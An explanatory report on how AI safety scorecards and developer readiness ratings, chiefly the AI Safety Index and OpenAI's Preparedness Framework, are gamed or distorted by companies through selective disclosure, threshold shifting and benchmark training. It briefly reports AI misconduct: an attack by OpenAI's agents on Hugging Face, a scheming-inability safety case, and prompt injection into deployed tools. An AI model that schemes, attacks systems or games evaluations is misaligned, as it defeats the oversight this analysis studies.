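# How AI safety scorecards and readiness ratings are gamed and distorted

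## What safety scorecards and readiness ratings are, and how they become distorted

A safety scorecard is a published set of grades that compares artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or their models, on safety. A readiness rating is a judgement, usually by the developer, of how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough for it to be used or released. Both exist because outsiders can check very little for themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, that users, insurers, investors and governments see few details of how companies build, test and guard their systems, and that some of those details should stay confidential. Outsiders therefore rely on someone else's grade, often based on evidence that the graded company chose to supply.

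### Three kinds of rating

Some ratings are grades that outside groups give to companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, picked seven experts to give letter grades to nine developers. Most of the evidence came from the companies: policy documents, research papers, survey answers, and system cards, which are the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safety findings. A good grade mainly helps a company's reputation. The institute hopes that comparable grades will pressure companies to meet higher standards, which can only work if customers, staff or investors care about the grades.

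Other ratings are scores on safety benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. HELM Safety, from a Stanford University research centre, covers areas including fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. The model's answers are the evidence, but the designers do most of the judging in advance, when they choose the questions and write the scoring rule. Stanford runs HELM Safety, but a developer can usually run a public benchmark at its own expense and then decide whether to publish the result. The developer can cite a high score in its launch announcement. A high score can also affect other ratings. The Future of Life Institute's experts see HELM Safety results when they grade companies on current harms, so an inflated score could raise a company's grade.

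Developers give readiness ratings to their own models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for example, sorts its models into risk levels under its Preparedness Framework. This kind of policy, called a safety framework, lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if they appear. The developer runs the tests or invites outsiders to run some of them, pays most of the cost, and judges the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group takes part in this process, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

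The reward here is permission to launch, which is probably worth more than any letter grade. In 2026 some of that permission came from the US government. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI opened it to the public on July 9. In June the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release. A finding that a model is dangerous can now cost its developer weeks of sales.

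Other rewards may come later. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into public purchasing and to settle what insurers cover. If governments do this, a good audit will help companies win contracts. The regulatory reward is hard to document, but a company with a good record of rating itself can argue that regulators should leave it alone.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) concludes from these incentives that developers scope their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. This is an inference from motive, and a company that wants to launch can still test in earnest. But a reader of the rating usually can't tell whether it did.

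### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard account of why ratings become distorted comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for a measure of the money supply. They tended to pick the measure that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked.

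At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, offered a law to cover the case. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the law is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reprints a first-person account in which Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. But the mechanism was real. McIntyre (2000) relays the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so money could move out of whatever the central bank was counting.

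Most people know Goodhart's law in the form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article was about ratings in the audit of British universities.

Goodhart's account also covers the people who do the measuring. Authorities that set a target want to report that they met it, so they may not intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the outcome. An internal safety team with a launch date to meet is in much the same position. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general failure as optimising for a metric past the point where further optimisation helps, so that it has no effect or does harm. A developer can reach that point without cheating, by training against one safety benchmark for long enough.

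Campbell's law is slightly older than Goodhart's and, unlike Goodhart's, also covers damage to the process being measured. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. His example was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could fail to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. They also undermined justice by bargaining with burglars, who could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

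Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote counts and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census for decades. If he was correct, a safety rating is most reliable while little depends on it, and a good past record is weak evidence that it will stay reliable once a launch depends on it.

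### How a rating parts from the facts

A rating can come apart from the facts in at least seven ways, and not all of them are dishonest.

False reporting is the simplest form of distortion. During President Nixon's campaign against crime, police lowered crime figures by not recording some offences and by classifying serious ones as less serious. An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it claimed an outside test that never took place.

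In selective disclosure, a developer publishes favourable evidence and leaves out the rest, without stating anything false. Model cards, the short documents that describe models, leave room for this. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for anyone to download. They found that 498 had a card but only 376 had safety-specific fields. The safety text often amounted to a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it or where it had failed. These counts show that information is missing but don't establish that developers hid it, and some may have had no results to hide. The amount of safety language varied by developer and was almost unrelated to a model's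 popularity, which looks more like developers following their usual practice than a plan to hide bad results.

Threshold shifting is changing the definition or requirements of a rating level as a model approaches it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Companies do have to revise rules they wrote before they understood the problem, but a revision looks bad when it comes just as the old rule is about to constrain the company.

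Optimising for the test is what happened around 1970 in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them by the gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. AI developers can do something similar by training a model on a benchmark's questions or on close copies of them. (Safetywashing, which means presenting a general gain in capability as a gain in safety, is a close relative.)

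Rating shopping is choosing the rater or auditor expected to give the best result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. When developers give outsiders deep access, they mostly do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and the developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company could approach several evaluators, sign with the most accommodating, and never disclose that it had approached the others.

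Raters also have interests of their own. An auditor may hope for another contract from the company it audits, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A nonprofit's interests are less obvious. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators. Companies get credit on one for completing the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute lists both openly, but it lets each expert decide how much weight to give an indicator, so outsiders can't work out how much these two affect the ratings.

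Ratings can also mislead through honest error, including when they go out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer grades on June 3, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, so anyone who consults those grades in the autumn is reading about older models. Other mistakes sometimes enter after the rater has finished. An AFP story that NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swapped the Index rankings of two Chinese developers, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, even though it had ranked DeepSeek correctly a few paragraphs earlier.

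### Gaming, error and narrow scope

Many misleading ratings are accurate but measure something narrower than readers assume. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the company grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, because they combine technical testing with governance and transparency. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, similarly argues that a company can hold a certificate from ISO, the international standards body, while running an unsafe system, because the certificate attests that the company followed the right procedures. Saparning makes this argument in support of a proposed licensing scheme and presents no data, but the point is a logical one that does not depend on data.

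These cases can be sorted by checking whether the rater's claim, in the rater's own words, was true. If it was true and its scope was plain, the mistake is the reader's. If it was false, the next question is whether somebody who gained from the falsehood knew about it. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, to show that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the argument had important gaps for such a serious decision. The review found no sign that anyone who gained from the gaps knew about them. It attributes them to the state of the field and does not allege gaming.

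Narrow scope can also serve as an excuse. When the teaching to the test in Texarkana came to light, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that one test, and they had delivered them. This was true under the contract, but the schools were paying for education and using the test as a sign of it, and the contractors profited from the difference. A developer that trains on a benchmark's questions and then advertises the score as evidence of safety exploits the same kind of difference, even if the score is accurate.

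When there are many ratings, the pattern of errors helps distinguish gaming from honest mistakes. Honest mistakes should make some ratings too high and others too low, while gamed ratings err in the beneficiary's favour and tend to cluster just on the right side of a threshold. With nine companies and a handful of big launches a year, there are seldom enough cases in AI to show such a pattern.

### Distortion in the other direction

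Ratings can also make a company's safety practices look worse than they are. The French developer Mistral, which releases models that users can download and modify, came last in the AI Safety Index and told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach. It had also not answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the index. The institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful but secretive company would get a lower grade than it deserved. Mistral may not be such a company, because the institute also found that it had weak safety benchmark results, which a lack of disclosure does not explain.

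People sometimes lower a score on purpose. Campbell had heard rumours of school programmes that gave the first test in a way designed to depress the results, so that the later gain would look larger. An AI developer could similarly make a new safeguard look more effective by comparing it with an unusually weak baseline. A rating can also be too pessimistic without any intent to mislead. A cautious developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may assign the higher risk level and later turn out to be wrong.

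### What would show a gap

The clearest evidence of distortion comes from a back-check, in which an independent person repeats the first rater's measurement. This shows both the size and the direction of any gap. But the comparison only works if the system hasn't changed in between, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The second tester therefore needs to use the same version and settings, because otherwise a different result doesn't show that the first was wrong.

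The next factor is inside access. An outside evaluator uncovered the Texarkana teaching, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment of the same kind. For AI, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so a clean outside audit today leaves that possibility open.

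Incidents are harder to dispute, but people often read too much into them. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools in use at more than ninety organisations during 2025, which no test before release could have observed. Such an attack shows that a system failed, but the earlier rating may still have been honest, and even correct if it allowed for some failures. A lack of incidents is weaker still as evidence of safety, because fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they run.

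The last kind of evidence is documents that a company did not mean to publish, but that an employee leaked or a court or regulator forced into the open. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalists with exposing practices that companies had kept private. These documents can settle the question of intent, which the other kinds of evidence mostly cannot. For example, a dated internal test result shows what the company knew when it published its rating.

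## The AI Safety Index: grading companies on what they disclose

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024. The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in early July, and the institute's home page still listed it as current in early October. The last winter edition came out in December, so the Winter 2026 edition is probably not due yet.

The index relies mostly on what companies publish about themselves, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more, without changing how it builds or tests its models.

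### How the panel reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute begins by choosing which companies to grade. For this edition, it looked at a public leaderboard of model quality on April 11, then considered which companies were still investing in leading models and which regions they came from. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the US; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France.

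Staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators. Each indicator is a set of facts on one topic, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (9) covers benchmark scores, privacy, military use and the record of real incidents.
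- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the companies' published safety frameworks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers published documents, voluntary commitments and public positions on regulation.

The evidence comes from public material and from a survey that the institute emailed to the companies on April 20. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, which let companies skip any question. Because of the June 3 cut-off, the grades do not reflect the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July.

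Seven experts, who the Future of Life Institute says volunteered, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each domain has a written scale describing what each grade from A to F looks like, so any number of companies can get good grades. But the experts choose their own weights within a domain, so one can treat a missing incident policy as decisive while another gives it little weight.

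The rest is arithmetic. Letters become numbers on the scale that US universities use (A is 4.0, B- is 2.7, D is 1.0, F is 0). The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the domains:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has or how serious its subject is. A company's record on real harms therefore counts as much as its record on sharing information.

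### The results

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 score | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
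| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | none | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Seven of the eight companies also in the Winter 2025 edition scored lower this time, and only Meta scored higher. The comparison is a little rough because the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on major incidents and on military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

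The letter grades exaggerate some differences. Each letter seems to mark the bottom of a range, and C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI dropped from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28. The Future of Life Institute itself gave both grades for that score, a C in the tables of its full report and a C+ in the text introducing the results. This looks like an error, perhaps a letter left over from the winter edition.

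### What xAI could gain from paperwork

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a good test of how far disclosure alone can move a grade. It failed overall with 0.65 and got a D in Information Sharing. Suppose it raised that one domain to a B- and changed nothing else. The domain score would go from 1.0 to 2.7, and a sixth of that difference is about 0.28. xAI's overall score would rise to about 0.93, which is a D-. It would pass Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and move from seventh place to fifth.

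The figure of 0.28 is approximate because the institute publishes domain letters but not the numbers behind them. xAI's six letters average 0.45 at face value, but its published score is 0.65, so some of the underlying scores must be higher than the face value of their letters. If a D covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, and a B- covers 2.7 to just under 3.0, the gain is between 0.23 and 0.33, and xAI ends up with a D- anywhere in that range.

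The table below gives the evidence on xAI that the Future of Life Institute showed its experts for the ten indicators, and what would improve each entry.

| Indicator | xAI's entry | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model) | Published, last updated in December 2025 | Posting current versions |
| Specification of how the model should behave | None | Writing and publishing one |
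| G7 reporting framework on AI | No submission | Completing a questionnaire |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signing the rest |
| Safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit | Signed, with implementation in progress | Finishing the implementation |
| The institute's own survey | No answer | Answering it |
| October 2025 Superintelligence Statement | No signatures | A signature from the leadership |
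| Reporting serious incidents | No information found | A written commitment, then actual reports |
| Talking openly about extreme risks | Musk does, the company does not | Company statements |
| Engagement with safety regulation | Few public positions | Supporting safety bills over time |

Four of these need only a signature or a completed form: the G7 report, the EU code, the survey and the Superintelligence Statement. Updating the system prompts takes an afternoon. A behaviour specification takes more work, because the institute excludes vague mission statements and wants concrete examples, ideally with evidence that the model behaves as described. But a company could publish a detailed specification well before its model followed it. Company statements about extreme risk take even less effort.

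The other indicators are harder to fake. A company can build a record of reporting incidents only by having incidents and reporting them honestly, and its record on regulation builds up over years of lobbying. Implementing the Seoul commitments means putting a safety framework into practice, but the evidence that a company has done so can be its own word. Anthropic's entry describes its framework as "substantially implemented" and cites the company's survey answer.

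Google DeepMind's B- suggests that xAI could get the same grade this way, although the experts have discretion and a sudden run of signatures from a company with xAI's reputation might not impress them. Google publishes neither its system prompts nor a detailed behaviour specification, and industry groups that represent it have fought several safety bills. But it submitted the G7 report, signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and answered the survey. It has also made a qualified commitment to tell governments about dangerous models, and its AI chief often warns about the risks. To match Google's signatures and forms, xAI would need to complete two questionnaires and sign the rest of one code.

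By contrast, xAI would have to change its product to gain as much in Current Harms. It got an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. If xAI fixed that problem and improved its other results enough to gain 1.7 points in the domain, its overall score would rise by the same 0.28.

xAI's score may also have fallen partly because the company did not answer a survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a C in Information Sharing. For the summer edition, xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began, and the grade fell to a D. That drop accounts for between 0.12 and 0.22 of the 0.52 points xAI lost overall, depending on the unpublished decimals behind the grades. The missing survey is probably only part of the reason for the lower grade, and most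 of the overall fall came from other domains, including a drop from D to F in Governance and Accountability.

Even if the institute dropped Information Sharing and averaged the other five domains, the companies would stay in almost the same order. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. Google DeepMind's grade would fall from C to C-. Disclosing more can therefore raise the grade of a company near a boundary, but it can't lift a company with poor results everywhere into the top three.

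### Taking the companies at their word

Disclosure also affects grades outside the Information Sharing domain. The Safety Frameworks grades are based on published documents. One Risk Assessment indicator rates how openly a company describes its methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests, and one Governance indicator rates how much of its whistleblowing policy is public.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also had to leave some important practices out of the index. For example, it doesn't grade how well a company protects its model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy), because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this.

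The experts sometimes had little to go on. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that member firms had done so, but it didn't name the firms or describe any incident. The evidence sheets include this announcement for all four companies. The claim may well be true, but experts can't tell from the sheets which of the four shared anything.

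The institute publishes the survey answers in full, which provides some safeguard against false claims because employees can compare the answers with what they see at work. Some answers also go against the company's interest, which makes them more credible. For example, OpenAI reported that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It was also the only company to explain how external testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks before internal use begins. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing specific for the experts to criticise.

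The index best captures the difference between companies' written policies and their conduct in its governance domain, where one indicator grades whistleblowing policies and another grades how companies treat critics. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent. They found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers could identify these mismatches because journalists and former employees had made the cases public. Outsiders are unlikely to learn in the same way that a company ran a weak test of whether its model could help someone develop biological weapons.

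The institute reports that companies without a safety framework gained a little in that domain for signing relevant commitments. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework, and neither has published one. The gain was very small, since Z.ai got a D-, helped by having a dedicated safety team, and Mistral got an F.

### When silence lowers a grade

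The index can also underrate a company that does more than it discloses. Mistral's complaint that the index does not suit its approach is fair for some indicators. Customers who download a Mistral model can write the system prompt and retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so indicators on those subjects fit Mistral less well than they fit a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

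But the objection doesn't explain most of the F. Mistral has no published safety framework, although it promised one at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment from the company to report serious incidents and no public reports of misuse. Mistral may have safeguards that outsiders don't know about, but if the institute gave credit for those, every company could claim excellent private practices and the grades would be worthless. An F suggests a broader failure than the evidence supports, but Mistral has given outsiders very little reason to trust it, and its poor benchmark results are some reason for distrust.

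The three Chinese companies have a better case. Their government regulates AI through binding rules, security assessments and technical standards, while US companies have relied more on voluntary promises. The institute concedes that this difference may partly explain why Chinese companies have made fewer voluntary commitments, and it gave the experts a summary of Chinese law for each domain. The summaries help, but several indicators still measure Western-style voluntary promises. One is the G7 reporting framework, where the evidence sheet marks each Chinese company's submission as missing, with a note that the company is not based in a G7 country.

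DeepSeek's silence may not be the company's choice. The evidence sheet cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. A low mark for communication would then reflect the Chinese government's restrictions more than how DeepSeek tests its models.

The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. A separate "insufficient evidence" mark would have been more accurate, but it would also have made silence more attractive to companies with something to hide, which is presumably a reason to avoid it.

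### The institute's own interests

The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and low grades help it make the case. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the winter edition, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that US AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

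Some of these views are in the index itself. It gives companies credit for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, which is the institute's own open letter. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute lists only one leader from the nine companies as a signatory, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang. A company could take safety seriously and still reject a ban, perhaps because it expected less careful rivals to ignore the ban.

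If an expert weighted the ten indicators equally, the signature could add at most about 0.07 points to an overall score (4.3, an A+, divided by 60). That is too little to affect most of the ranking, and Anthropic earned a B+ in the domain without its leaders signing. But Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so the signature may have determined which of them came fifth.

The indicator on regulation probably matters more. The domain's scale gives an A only to companies that push publicly and in legislatures for stronger safety standards, and an F for messaging that "actively undermines safety regulation". The evidence on Anthropic includes a $20 million donation to a group that supports AI guardrails, while the evidence on OpenAI includes a co-founder's role in a political fund that fights what it considers burdensome rules. People who want more regulation will find this scale reasonable,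 but those who think a particular bill is badly written will object that it can treat opposition to the bill as opposition to safety.

The institute says it picked its experts for their knowledge and their lack of conflicts of interest. At least one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. This is not a financial conflict, and people who know AI safety well tend to have opinions about it. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics. Confidentiality may also let professors grade more frankly, since companies that fund research in the field can't see their individual grades.

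However, the graded companies don't pay for the index and can't choose who grades them, which rules out rating shopping. The institute also publishes its evidence at length, so a reader who distrusts the grades can look up the facts behind them. This makes its bias easier to correct for than that of a rater whose income depends on the company. A reader can ignore the two or three indicators that reflect the institute's politics and still get nearly the same ranking.

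### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only the companies' published safety frameworks. It uses 65 criteria with set weights, so a reader can trace a score back to its parts, which the institute's discretionary grades don't allow. SaferAI is also much harsher. In its assessment Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have reached only 51%. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a B- in the same area. (Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so the two raters may not have graded the same text.)

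Agreement between the two ratings would be weak confirmation, because the Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and also drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the scoring. If SaferAI missed something in a company's policy, the institute's experts could easily have missed it too. SaferAI's set weights don't solve the verification problem either, because SaferAI is still grading what a company has written down.

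GuideLight, another rater, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 2.50, in August 2026. A month earlier, the institute had scored Anthropic 0.38 points higher than OpenAI. Reasonable graders can evidently disagree about which of the two leading companies is safer, and a buyer who chooses between them because one got a C+ and the other a C is reading too much into the grades.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the Stanford centre that runs HELM Safety, avoids much of this problem by making a narrower claim. Its first two editions, published in October 2023 and May 2024, measured how open developers were about their models. A developer that publishes more to raise its score has become more transparent, which is what the index is for. The same behaviour distorts a safety index, because readers take the grade as evidence of how the company acts.

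### Whether grades change what companies do

There is no direct evidence that a grade has changed how any company tests or releases its models. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), then 2.67 and 2.66. Over the same year, Anthropic and three other leading companies weakened their pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the results as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

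The most informative indicators are those that are most expensive to meet. One covers whether a company runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause serious harm. This indicator was already in the winter edition, but in the summer edition the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it was graded on. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

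Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, and its grades went up in every domain except Existential Safety, where it still has an F, and Current Harms, where it dropped from D+ to D-. Some of the improvement was in practice, since Meta also ran more internal and external evaluations, but some was only promised. The new framework commits Meta to publishing a behaviour specification, which it had not done by June. The grade probably didn't cause any of these changes. Meta reorganised its leadership in 2025, and reviewers linked the company's new attitude to the reorganisation. Five of the nine companies also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached.

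xAI's system prompts show the same problem of attribution. Publishing them counts in xAI's favour, but the company started after two incidents in 2025 in which someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, once leading the chatbot to make racially charged statements. Embarrassment in the press seems to have done what a scorecard had not.

To encourage companies to improve, the Future of Life Institute lists on its website ways each one could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Many of these would take a lot of work, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI. Others invite gaming, such as the advice that Mistral improve its weak benchmark results, because the easiest way to do that is to train on the benchmarks.

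So far, though, there is little sign that companies are collecting the easy points. Those points would show up in the Information Sharing grade, which fell for six of the eight companies between the winter and summer editions and rose only for Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI could probably have avoided an F by filling in some forms, but it didn't. The most likely explanation is that a nonprofit's letter grade matters very little to a company that raises billions from investors regardless. That fits Campbell's view that people don't game an indicator while little depends on it. If government buyers or insurers began to require a D- or better, companies would probably submit the missing forms within weeks.

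## OpenAI's Preparedness ratings: judging one's own model before release

OpenAI has recently rated its own models fairly strictly under the Preparedness Framework, even though a strict rating can delay a launch. The consequences of a rating are the weaker part of the system, because OpenAI has a lot of freedom to decide those too.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI published the first version, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It centred on a scorecard for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. For each, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, once before adding safeguards and once after. The second score determined whether the model could be released. OpenAI explained in 2024 that a model rated above medium had to wait until safeguards brought its score down to medium.

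Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the second score, which came from rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI now rates what the model can do without safeguards, then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. It had come to see the old method as flawed. That seems right, since a model that refuses to help in a test may still help someone who knows how to trick it. But safeguards that once had to lower a score now have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework sets no number for that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" for this kind of reason.

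OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion and removed the low and medium levels, which it said had not affected its decisions in practice. The framework now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit, though it still studies it under other policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2023 version had, after all, described a critical level at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

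### What High and Critical mean

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
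| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Every High rating requires security controls against theft and tampering. If the rating is in the biological or cybersecurity category, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company.

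Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which lists no safeguards for Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what a Critical standard would be. When version 2 was published, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Who tests and who decides

Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets pass marks in advance. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages of creating a threat, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

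Staff then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside evaluators. It considers the pass marks but isn't bound by them, so it can rate a model High on thin evidence, and it could just as easily explain away a worrying result. OpenAI promises outside testing only for models that it thinks warrant it, and only "when available and feasible".

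The group also recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive, or someone he picks, makes the final decision. The framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a launch by delaying. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this power. Removing it might not achieve much by itself, since leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and could replace anyone who said no too often. Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework.

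The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check. It can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the board has to learn of a disagreement in time. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so at least some people without a role in the decision can see when leadership has overruled the group.

The 2023 framework gave the testing and forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team, but it is unclear who does this work now. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

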